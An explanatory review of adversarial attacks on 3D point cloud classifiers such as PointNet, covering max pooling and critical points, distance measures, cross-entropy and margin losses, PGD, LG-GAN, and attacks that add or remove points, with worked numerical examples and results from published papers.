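# Adversarial attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers and the maximisation of target-label confidence

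## What is a point cloud classifier, and what counts as an attack on it?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually taken from the surface of a computer model or from a sensor such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "chair" or "airplane", to such a set. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the fields that use neural networks on 3D data. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by moving, adding or removing the right points, even though a person would still recognise the object. Researchers first found this weakness in networks that process photographs. Most attacks search for a small change that raises the network's confidence in a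 wrong label or lowers its confidence in the right one.

A computer stores a cloud of n points as an array with n rows and three columns, where each row holds the x, y and z coordinates of one point. The order of the rows doesn't matter, so n! different arrays can represent the same shape. An image's pixels, by contrast, sit on a fixed grid, and an attacker can change their values but cannot add pixels. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) stress in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that points can go anywhere in space, which gives an attacker a very large number of possible changes to search through. The altered cloud may also have more or fewer points than the original, so the usual ways of measuring a change to an image don't fit.

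### PointNet

Researchers used to avoid the ordering problem by converting a cloud into a grid of small cubes (voxels) or a set of rendered pictures. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that works on the raw points instead, and this network became the standard model to attack in research papers.

PointNet starts by applying a small network, h, to each point separately. The weights are the same for every point. The three coordinates go in and 1,024 numbers, called features, come out, so a cloud of n points becomes a table with n rows and 1,024 columns. Next comes max pooling: in each column the network keeps the largest value and discards the rest. This leaves one list of 1,024 numbers for the entire cloud, and since the largest value in a column does not depend on the order of the rows, neither does the list. A further network, γ, turns the list into k scores, one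 for each of the k possible labels. In symbols,

$$f(X)=\gamma\Big(\max_{x_i\in X} h(x_i)\Big)$$

where the maximum applies to each feature separately. The full design also has two auxiliary networks that try to bring the points and their features into a standard alignment.

The pooling step improves accuracy considerably. When Qi and colleagues fed unsorted rows into an ordinary network, it labelled 24.2% of test objects correctly. Sorting the rows first raised this to 45.0%, and using max pooling instead, without the alignment networks, raised it to 87.1%.

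An example with only two features shows what max pooling discards. A cloud has four points in a plane, A = (0, 0), B = (3, 1), C = (1, 2) and D = (1, 1), and h returns the two coordinates of each point. The largest first coordinate is 3, from B, and the largest second coordinate is 2, from C, so the pooled list is (3, 2). The list stays the same if we delete A and D, or if we add fifty points with first coordinates no greater than 3 and second coordinates no greater than 2. Deleting B changes it to (1, 2). If γ uses the first pooled number as the score for the label "wide" and the second as the score for "tall", the full cloud scores 3 for wide and 2 for tall. Without B, the scores are 1 and 2, so the label changes from wide to tall.

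B and C are the critical points of this cloud because only their features pass through the pooling to γ. Qi and colleagues proved that every cloud has a critical set, with at most as many points as there are pooled features, and that the output does not change as long as this set remains and any extra points stay within certain bounds. The theorem covers the formula above. The alignment networks also pool over the points, so they have critical points of their own. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, the limit on the size of the critical set would allow every point to be critical, but one point often supplies the largest value for many features, and the set is then much smaller than the cloud.

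Qi and colleagues read this as an explanation of robustness. Their evidence was that PointNet's accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points when they removed half the points, depending on how they chose which to keep. But they did not choose the points to cause errors. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, saw the same property as a weakness, because an attacker who knows which few points determine the output can ignore the rest. The theorem is a limited guide for attackers, though, because it does not rank the critical points by importance and applies only to networks where a single point determines each pooled feature, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) observe in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*.

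PointNet treats each point in isolation until the pooling step, but two later networks that appear throughout the literature on attacks combine information from neighbouring points before then. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network of the same name that applies small PointNets to overlapping neighbourhoods, then repeats the process on the results to describe larger and larger regions. DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), computes features from pairs made up of a point and one of its nearest neighbours. It finds the neighbours again at every layer, using the previous layer's features, so two points that are far apart in space can become neighbours in later layers.

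### Confidence and the kinds of attack

The raw scores that a classifier gives its labels are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), label i with logit $z_i$ receives the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

where K is the number of labels. This probability is the network's confidence in the label. In the toy example the logits 3 and 2 give "wide" a confidence of 73%, and deleting B cuts it to 27%. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because only the gaps between them matter. With two labels, a lead of 5 already means a confidence of 99.3%. So a high confidence tells us that one logit is well ahead of the others, and it is no guarantee that the label is right. An attacker who wants to maximise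 confidence in a wrong label has to push its logit up relative to the rest.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that the network gives a wrong output. Papers formalise this in two ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, set a budget ε and look for any altered cloud that gets a different label and is less than ε away from the original. Xiang and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the label they want. The first approach gives an accuracy at a given budget and the second gives an average size of change, so their results are hard to compare directly. Many experiments also leave out clouds that the network already misclassified, since these need no attack.

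Xiang and colleagues' attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier predicts that label. An untargeted attack, such as Zhang and colleagues', succeeds with any wrong label. This is easier because the attacker can settle for whichever wrong label is closest. Success rates in two papers may therefore not be comparable if one attack is targeted and the other is not.

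Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute its gradients, the rates at which the scores change as each coordinate moves. A black-box attacker has no such access. Wicker and Kwiatkowska describe black-box attackers who can only send inputs to the network and look at the outputs, and in some extreme cases have only a stock of past input-output pairs. A black-box attacker can build the attack on a surrogate, a network that the attacker can inspect, and hope that it also fools the original network. Naderi and Bajić use "gray-box" for partial knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also divides attacks on a model's inputs into white-box and black-box in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy for machine learning in general.

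### ModelNet40

Much of the evidence comes from ModelNet, a large collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built for *3D ShapeNets*. Its ModelNet40 benchmark has 12,311 models in 40 classes of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. PointNet's developers sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each model and scaled the points to fit a sphere of radius 1, and many later papers do the same. PointNet labels 89.2% of the test objects correctly.

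These are clean clouds that cover an object from every side, which a sensor viewing a real object from one angle would not produce. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, point out that even people struggle to tell some of the classes apart, such as chair and stool, so an untargeted attack that turns one into the other achieves little. For most of their experiments they kept 16 classes with more distinctive shapes. The classes are also very uneven in size, so Xiang and colleagues attacked only objects from the ten largest.

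### Measuring the change

Let S be the original cloud and S′ the altered one. If the attacker only moves points, each point has a counterpart, and the L2 distance adds up the movements:

$$D_2(S,S')=\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert s_i-s'_i\rVert^2}$$

This works only if both clouds have the same number of points and the rows still match up. Swapping two rows would give a large L2 distance between two identical clouds. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid the problem by comparing each point with the nearest point of the other cloud. In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, they are

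$$D_C(S,S')=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

$$D_H(S,S')=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

Chamfer takes the average over the altered points and Hausdorff takes the worst case.

Suppose a point cloud has four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. One attacker moves the last point right by 0.4. Another moves all four points right by 0.2.

| Measure | Last point moves by 0.4 | Every point moves by 0.2 |
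|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chamfer, one-way, squared | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hausdorff, one-way, squared | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Chamfer, one-way, not squared | 0.1 | 0.2 |

L2 and squared Chamfer do not distinguish between the two changes, but Hausdorff penalises the lone outlier. Zhang and colleagues preferred Chamfer because stray points are common in 3D sensing and they wanted a measure that tolerates a few of them.

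The last row of the table shows why comparing numbers across papers is risky. Zhang and colleagues do not square the distances, which makes the outlier count as the smaller of the two changes. The direction of measurement matters too. If an attacker deletes the point 3, every remaining point still coincides with an original one, so both one-way formulas above give zero, but the squared Hausdorff distance from the original cloud to the altered one is 1. Naderi and Bajić add both directions for Chamfer and make averaging optional; without averaging, the 0.04 in the table becomes 0.32. Their Hausdorff formula measures from the original points to the altered ones, but their written description has it the other way round. As written, the formula gives zero if an attacker only adds a point, however far away it is.

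### The first attacks

Attacks on image classifiers were about five years old when researchers began trying them on point clouds. In *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*, Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018) wrote that nobody had yet studied adversarial examples for networks that work on 3D representations. They applied an existing image attack to the point coordinates that PointNet takes as input, nudging them in the direction that raises the score of a chosen wrong label. The attack reached the chosen label in 379 of 400 attempts. Each coordinate could shift by up to 0.9, which is a generous limit, but on average the attack needed a limit of only 0.045.

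At about the same time, Xiang and colleagues were not impressed by this attack on PointNet and argued that image methods do not suit such irregular data. They designed attacks that shift points or add new ones, but the quantity they minimised still came from an image attack. Shifting points worked for all 2,250 pairs of object and target label that they tried. In January 2019, Liu and colleagues adapted several more image attacks to PointNet and PointNet++. Their targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded 79.6% of the time, and the network's average confidence in its answer in those cases was 97.0%.

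Researchers agreed less about which changes an attacker should be allowed to make. Xiang and colleagues ruled out removing points, so that the cloud would still cover the object's surface. Wicker and Kwiatkowska thought removal was the more realistic threat, because sensors often miss parts of an object. They also objected to changing every point a little, a practice carried over from attacks on images. They argued that people already find point clouds hard to recognise, and that shifting every point could destroy the structure that makes recognition possible. In one of their examples, they removed 32 of the 2,048 points in a point cloud of a man in a winter coat and a beanie, and PointNet classified the remaining points as a plant.

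## How does an attack raise the network's confidence in a wrong label?

Getting a wrong label and keeping the change small are conflicting aims, so most attacks add them into one number and search for the altered cloud that makes this number as small as possible. In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the attacker solves

$$\min_{S'}\; f(S')+\lambda\,D(S,S')$$

Here D is a distance such as L2 or Chamfer, and f is the adversarial loss, which falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. λ sets the penalty for moving points. If it is too high, the attack hardly moves anything and fails, and if it is too low, the attack succeeds but distorts the object. Other attacks drop the distance term and forbid any change larger than a budget ε.

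Either way, f must have a slope that shows which way to move each point. The predicted label has no such slope, because it stays the same as a point moves and then suddenly changes.

### Two adversarial losses

Cross-entropy is the loss that researchers usually minimise when they train a classifier. An attacker can minimise it for a wrong target label t:

$$f_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

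It approaches zero as confidence in the target approaches 100%, and it grows without limit as that confidence approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits is simple. The first term contributes −1 for the target logit and nothing for the others. Differentiating the second term with respect to $z_i$ gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_i$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=t]$$

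where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other label. So the gradient is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the target. Following it downhill raises the target's logit and lowers each rival's in proportion to that rival's current probability.

Xiang and colleagues use a margin loss instead:

$$f_{\text{margin}}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i-z_t,\;0\Big)$$

This loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the target's score. Its gradient with respect to the scores is 1 for that highest-scoring other label, −1 for the target and 0 for the rest. Once the target has the highest score, both the loss and the gradient are zero.

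Suppose a network gives a bottle the logits 4 for "bottle", 2 for "vase" and 1 for "chair", and the attacker wants the network to label it "vase". After some steps of the attack, the logits are 3, 3.5 and 1.

| Bottle, vase, chair | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 3, 3.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | 35.9%, 59.2%, 4.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| Its gradient | 0.844, −0.886, 0.042 | 0.359, −0.408, 0.049 |
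| Margin loss | 2 | 0 |
| Its gradient | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the start, the gradients of the two losses point in nearly the same direction. By the second column, the network already predicts "vase", so the margin loss stops increasing the confidence, which is only 59%, while cross-entropy continues to increase it.

An attacker who wants a more decisive result can ask for an extra margin. The formula comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the image paper from which the margin loss on point clouds descends:

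$$f_\kappa=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, this is the loss above. With κ = 5, the attack in the example continues until "vase" leads by 5 logits, which guarantees a confidence of at least 98.7% when there are three labels. With 40 labels, the same lead guarantees only 79%, because the 39 other labels could all be exactly 5 logits behind. The logit margin therefore affects confidence but does not determine it.

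The two losses are closer relatives than they look. The margin loss has a gradient that jumps whenever a different rival becomes the strongest, and *MMA Training* (2018), a paper about training more robust classifiers, smooths it by replacing the inner maximum with a log-sum-exp:

$$f_{\text{soft}}=\log\sum_{i\neq t}e^{z_i}-z_t$$

The gradient of this smooth version is proportional to the gradient of cross-entropy. Working out the factor gives

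$$\nabla f_{\text{CE}}=(1-p_t)\,\nabla f_{\text{soft}}$$

Cross-entropy thus behaves like a smooth margin loss whose gradient is scaled down as confidence in the target label rises. In the example, the scaling factor falls from 0.886 at the start to 0.408 later, and it would be 0.01 at 99% confidence.

### What the choice of loss changes

This fading limits how large a lead a targeted attack can give the target label. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits during attacks on image classifiers in *Logit Margin Matters*. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing. In the two-label case, a lead of 6 leaves only 0.25% of the gradient's initial strength. Dividing all logits by a constant such as 5 before applying softmax delays the fading, so the lead keeps growing. The extra lead is of little use against the attacked network,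 which already gives the wrong label, but it can help fool a different network.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy of the right label, so the gradient is tiny at the start if the network is very sure of that label. If the right label's logit is 20 higher than that of its only rival, the rival's probability is about two in a billion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the right label's probability to exactly 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace failed attacks to rounding errors of this kind. To correct for them, they rescale the logits by the size of the right label's lead before computing the loss. They tested this on images, but the arithmetic involves only the logits, so it applies equally to point clouds. Without such a step, a researcher may conclude that a network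 is robust when the attack has only lost its gradient.

The best evidence on which loss to choose also comes from images. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses in targeted attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, with the target label picked at random. The margin loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average L2 change was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Replacing the logits in the margin formula with probabilities reduced the success rate to 44%, and a loss that pushes the target's probability up to 0.5 succeeded 55% of the time.

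Losses defined directly on the target's probability $p_t$ do badly because their gradient is tiny when $p_t$ is small. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, so if $p_t$ starts at one in a million, the slope is about the same. The attacker has to multiply the loss by a huge constant to move $p_t$ at all, and once $p_t$ starts to rise, that constant makes the loss outweigh the distance term. For the loss that aims at 0.5, Carlini and Wagner needed a constant of a million on average. Taking the logarithm, as cross-entropy does, removes the factor $p_t$ from the derivative.

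"Confidence maximisation" is therefore a loose name for a family of losses. Minimising cross-entropy maximises the target's probability, but the margin loss only makes the target score higher than every other class, by a margin the attacker chooses. A third loss, which Weng and colleagues take from earlier work, is $-z_t$, the negative of the target's logit. It ignores the other classes' logits, so adding 5 to every logit would lower this loss by 5 without changing any probability.

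### From logits to coordinates

An attacker cannot set the logits directly and has to move points. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor is the gradient from the table above, and the second measures how each logit changes as point i moves. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the result for all points in one backward pass.

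The four-point cloud used earlier to explain max pooling scored 3 for "wide", because of B = (3, 1), and 2 for "tall", because of C = (1, 2). With "tall" as the target, the margin loss is therefore 1. Only B's horizontal coordinate and C's vertical coordinate affect this loss, which falls as B moves left or C moves up. Moving each point by 0.6 in these directions changes the scores to 2.4 for "wide" and 2.6 for "tall", so the label flips and confidence in "tall" rises from 27% to 55%. A and D have a gradient of zero because neither supplies a maximum. Liu and colleagues point out that max pooling in PointNet and PointNet++ also leaves gradient attacks with no gradient for such points.

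The raw gradient gives a direction, but its length depends on the network and the loss, so attacks rescale it. Liu and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Suppose one point has the downhill direction (3, 4, 0), another has (0.03, 0.04, 0), and ε is 0.1.

- The sign method keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so both points move by (0.1, 0.1, 0). A point whose three gradient coordinates are all nonzero can move only along one of eight diagonals.
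- Per-point normalisation divides each point's gradient by its own length. Both points move by (0.06, 0.08, 0), a distance of 0.1 in the correct direction, although the second point hardly matters to the loss.
- Whole-cloud normalisation divides everything by the length of the full gradient. The first point moves by about (0.06, 0.08, 0) and the second by a hundredth of that.

In preliminary tests with repeated steps, Liu and colleagues found little difference in success rate between the three methods, but the resulting point clouds look different. Whole-cloud normalisation concentrates the perturbation where it has most effect and can move a few points far from the object. Per-point normalisation produces no such outliers but disturbs many more points.

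### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, takes one step of size ε and stops. For a target label the step goes downhill on the target's loss,

$$S'=S-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_S f(S)\big)$$

and for an untargeted attack it goes uphill on the loss of the right label. The method is fast, but it treats the loss as if it were a flat slope all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the slope as it goes:

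1. Start at the original cloud, or at a random cloud within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the adversarial loss at the current cloud.
3. Move the points a small step in the downhill direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, replace the cloud with the nearest one that the budget allows. For a limit on each coordinate, this means clipping the coordinates that have gone too far. For a limit on L2 distance, it means shrinking the whole change, so a change of 0.3 under a budget of 0.2 shrinks to two thirds of its size.
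5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Such a search may not find the best attack, because the loss has many separate low points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Yu and colleagues report that PGD with cross-entropy nonetheless often makes networks look more robust than they are. Both findings can be true, because the same rounding error can affect every restart.

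Liu and colleagues ran one-step and ten-step attacks with cross-entropy on undefended networks. All the attacks in the table are untargeted and start only from clouds that the network labels correctly. The last column uses the 16 classes with distinctive shapes.

| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole-cloud | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% |
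| Ten steps, whole-cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% |
| Ten steps, clipped moves | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% |
| Ten steps, points stay on surface | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% |
| One step, per-point | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% |
| Ten steps, per-point | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often with ten steps than with one in every column, and the gain was largest against PointNet++. The single-step attack, FGSM, succeeded less often against PointNet++ than against PointNet, but the ten-step attack succeeded more often, so the apparent robustness of PointNet++ to FGSM reflected a weak attack. The ten-step attack also changed the clouds less. On the 16 classes, it moved them an average L2 distance of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the single step.

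The clipped version limits each point's move to about the average distance between neighbouring points, which rules out distant outliers. This lowered success on PointNet from 90.1% to 77.0%, so most of the attack's successes don't depend on such outliers. Keeping every point on the object's surface lowered success much further, to 26.0%. That rate is still notable for a change that only slides points along the original shape, but it falls to 4.3% on the 16 distinctive classes, so many of the successes on the full set may have been swaps between similar classes.

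The per-point rows used ε = 0.05 for each point, while the whole-cloud rows used ε = 1 for the entire cloud. If all 1,024 points had moved by 0.05, the L2 distance would have been 1.6. The distance for the single-step attack was 1.2, which is consistent with many points having no gradient and not moving.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD uses whatever budget the attacker sets. Xiang and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that works, which means finding the right λ for each object and target. They do this with a binary search:

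1. Pick a value of λ and minimise the adversarial loss plus λ times the distance with a gradient-based optimiser.
2. If the network gives the target label, record the altered cloud and its distance, then raise λ to demand a smaller change.
3. If it doesn't, lower λ.
4. After ten rounds, return the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

Carlini and Wagner write the same objective with a constant c in front of the loss, so a large c corresponds to a small λ. Their search took much more computation, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each.

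In 2,250 successful attacks, Xiang and colleagues moved points in 25 objects from each of ten classes to make the network give each object each of the other nine labels. The mean L2 change was 0.30, with 0.09 needed for the easiest pair of classes and 0.47 for the hardest. Each cloud had 1,024 points and fitted inside a sphere of radius 1. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others moved by no more than 0.03.

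Even with a 100% success rate, the wrong labels can be fragile. With κ = 0, the margin loss vanishes as soon as the target label leads, leaving only the distance term to move the points. That term pulls them back towards their original positions, so the search is designed to return clouds that only just get the wrong label. The targeted attacks of Liu and colleagues reach much higher confidence, 97.0% on average, because they use cross-entropy, which keeps raising the target's confidence after the label has changed.

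Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed in *LG-GAN* that the attacks had slightly shifted the centre of each point cloud. When they moved the centre back to the origin, the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' L2 attack on PointNet dropped from 100% to 0%, while that of an iterative gradient attack dropped only from 73.0% to 72.8%.

### Training a generator

Optimisation is also slow, taking about 41 seconds per object in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Their alternative, LG-GAN, is a neural network that learns to produce adversarial clouds, so each new attack needs only one forward pass.

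The generator takes a cloud of 2,048 points and a target label. Layers borrowed from PointNet++ extract features at four scales, from every point down to one in eight. The generator brings these features back to full resolution, combines them with the original coordinates and passes them through a stack of layers that receive the target label again and again. The output is a new position for every point. A second network, the discriminator, trains alongside the generator and learns to tell patches of clean clouds from patches of altered ones. The generator minimises

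$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy for the target label, the second is the L2 distance from the original cloud, and the third penalises clouds that the discriminator identifies as altered. The first two terms make up the objective from the start of the section. A search uses the gradient to change the coordinates of a single cloud, while training uses it to change the generator's weights to suit all the training clouds and targets together. The attacker needs PointNet's gradients only during training.

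Zhou and colleagues compared the targeted attacks on PointNet as follows.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 | Chamfer | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation with L2 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 40.8 |
| One gradient step | 12.2% | 0.15 | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| Iterative gradient | 73.0% | 0.31 | 0.132 | 0.275 |
| LG-GAN | 98.3% | 0.35 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

LG-GAN is about a thousand times faster than optimisation and nearly as successful, but it changes the point clouds much more. Training took about eight hours, so by these figures the method saves time only after about 700 objects. In the centring test, its success rate fell from 98.2% to 82.6%, a smaller drop than for optimisation.

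Without the discriminator, the generator still succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the L2 distance was smaller, at 0.25. Zhou and colleagues argue that the discriminator smooths surfaces and suppresses outliers but distorts the overall shape more. They also found lamps and staircases especially hard to turn into other classes, which they attribute to the objects' shapes.

LG-GAN was much weaker when trained against PointNet++, succeeding 50.4% of the time. Optimisation still reached 100%, while the iterative gradient attack reached only 4.9%. LG-GAN has one attempt at each object, whereas optimisation can repeatedly adjust its result against the actual network. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reports the same ranking on PointNet, with optimisation attacks at 100% and LG-GAN slightly below.

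Success rates for the iterative gradient attack vary a lot between papers. On PointNet, the rate is 73.0% in the table above and 90.1% in the untargeted tests by Liu and colleagues, while *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) reports 99.68%. The attack's goal, budget and number of steps can all change the rate, so readers can learn little about the network from a rate reported without them.

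### Uneven steps

Gradient attacks are still widely used. *APC* (2026), a defence paper, cites PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks as its examples of methods that refine a change step by step. The common complaint about the early versions is that their changes are easy to see. *PWAVEP* (2026), another defence paper, describes outliers that are clearly separated from the object's surface.

In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual attacks for moving every point by the same amount and treating every cloud alike, although some points matter more than others and some clouds are harder to attack. Their untargeted attack, WAAttack, uses the margin loss with an extra margin κ and changes the update in two ways.

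The first change is a weight for each point, equal to the length of its gradient divided by the largest single gradient coordinate in the cloud, so that influential points move further and the rest hardly move. If each point moves along its own gradient, multiplying that direction by the weight gives back the original gradient on a common scale, so the change amounts to whole-cloud normalisation with a different divisor. When Chen and colleagues compared divisors on DGCNN, the largest coordinate gave a success rate of 99.7%, while the gradient's L2 length, which Liu and colleagues used, gave 93.3% with slightly less distortion. The weights reduced the L2 and Chamfer distances considerably and raised the Hausdorff distance slightly, as expected when a few points account for most of the movement.

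The second change adapts the step size to each cloud. The attack takes a trial step and checks how much of the starting loss the step removed. If the step removed more than 4%, the step size stays the same. If the loss fell by less than that, the next step is 1.6 times as long, and if it didn't fall at all, the next step is 0.8 times as long. Clouds that are hard to attack thus get larger steps, while easy ones aren't changed more than necessary. In tests on four networks, this made the attack faster and more successful.

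A slower variant, SubAttack, randomly splits the cloud into four parts. At every iteration it tries a step on each of the 15 possible combinations of parts and keeps the one with the best score, which improves as the loss falls and worsens as distortion grows. A finer split gives smaller changes but takes much longer. On DGCNN, going from four parts to eight cut the L2 distance from 0.27 to 0.24 and raised the time per cloud from 2 seconds to nearly 14.

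On PointNet with ModelNet40, WAAttack and SubAttack both succeeded every time. WAAttack made an average L2 change of 0.18 and took 0.26 seconds, while SubAttack made a change of 0.16 and took 0.98 seconds. When Chen and colleagues ran the attack of Xiang and colleagues for comparison, it needed a change of 0.77 and took 93.6 seconds. Differences in set-up are very unlikely to explain the gain in speed. The reduction in the size of the change is harder to judge, because Xiang and colleagues reported an average of only 0.30 in their own test. That test scaled clouds to a sphere instead of a cube and used targeted attacks, which should need larger changes than untargeted ones.

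## How can adding, removing or moving a few points change the label?

PointNet accepts any number of points because max pooling always reduces them to 1,024 features. An attacker can therefore remove points, or add new ones while leaving the original object unchanged. Adding points has no equivalent in a fixed-size image. Researchers have explored moving existing points more than adding or removing points, according to *APC*.

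Adding points creates a large search problem. Each new point has three coordinates that can take any value, so an attacker who adds 50 points has to choose 150 numbers. Even a coarse grid with 100 positions along each axis has a million places for a single point and about half a trillion for a pair. The attacker can use gradients to guide the search only after giving the new points starting positions.

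### Adding single points

Xiang and colleagues solve this with a method they call initialise-and-shift:

1. Copy some of the cloud's existing points, preferably critical ones, and leave the copies exactly on top of the originals.
2. Move only the copies, using gradients to minimise the margin loss plus a penalty on the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance.
3. Discard the copies that have barely moved.

At first the copies change neither the distance nor PointNet's output, because a duplicate cannot alter a maximum. In the earlier four-point example, the cloud scored 3 for "wide" because of B = (3, 1) and 2 for "tall" because of C = (1, 2). If a copy of C moves up to (1, 3.2), the score for "tall" rises to 3.2 and the label changes to "tall", even though the four original points haven't moved. Adding points can raise pooled features but never lower them, so to reduce the 3 for "wide" the attacker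 would have to move or remove B.

This attack reached the target label for all 2,250 pairs of object and target, with either penalty. It added 51 points on average with the Chamfer penalty and 88 with the Hausdorff penalty. Adding fewer points did not make the Chamfer version harder to notice, because the Chamfer penalty stays low when only a few points are far from the object. Some ended up as far as 0.42 away, compared with 0.18 for Hausdorff, in clouds scaled to a sphere of radius 1. With the Chamfer penalty, the attack added fewer points for the hardest pair of classes (49) than for the easiest (58), but the Chamfer distance was about 23 times as large for the hardest pair.

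### Adding clusters and miniature objects

Scattered points look like noise, so Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact shapes that a person might take for harmless objects nearby. Points tend to get stuck close to where they start, which makes the starting position important. To find good positions, the attacker looks at objects that already have the target label:

1. Take eight random objects from the target class and, from each, the 32 critical points that supply the most pooled features.
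2. Group these 256 points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and discards isolated points.
3. Keep the largest one, two or three groups.
4. Use each group as the start of a 32-point cluster, or place a miniature airplane of 64 points at its centre.
5. Minimise the margin loss together with a penalty on the distance from the object. A second penalty limits the width of each cluster, or the change to each airplane's shape.

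The airplanes stand for small drones that an attacker might fly around the object. The table gives the average success rates over all pairs of classes and the rates for the hardest pair.

| Shapes added | Clusters, average | Clusters, hardest pair | Airplanes, average | Airplanes, hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78.8% | 4% | 54.6% | 8% |
| Two | 98.2% | 64% | 93.8% | 20% |
| Three | 99.3% | 80% | 97.3% | 56% |

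With 25 objects per pair, 4% is a single success. Each cluster could also be smaller when there were more of them. A lone cluster was 0.54 across on average, compared with 0.18 for each of three. Airplanes did worse than clusters because the attack could hardly change their shape.

Xiang and colleagues' targeted attacks had a success rate above 99% in only four of nine settings: moving points, adding single points with either penalty, and adding three clusters. In their abstract, they report that rate for all their targeted attacks.

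### Removing points

An attacker who removes points has a finite number of options, but far too many to try. There are about 10²¹⁸ ways to choose 200 points out of 1,024. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for a quick estimate of how much each point matters. They define the contribution of point $x_i$ as the rise in the loss for the right label y when the point is missing:

$$c_i=\mathcal{L}(X\setminus\{x_i\},y)-\mathcal{L}(X,y)$$

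A positive value means that the point was helping the network classify the cloud. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. Zheng and colleagues instead move the point continuously towards the centre of the cloud, where it carries little information about the object's shape. To check this substitution, they made two versions of each of thousands of clouds, one with 100 points deleted and one with the same 100 points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time.

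The slope of the loss along the line to the centre then provides a score for every point in one backward pass:

$$s_i=-r_i^2\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre. If moving the point inwards raises the loss, the derivative is negative and the score is positive. The factor $r_i^2$ gives outer points more weight. With a derivative of −0.5, a point at distance 0.8 scores 0.32 and a point at distance 0.4 scores 0.08.

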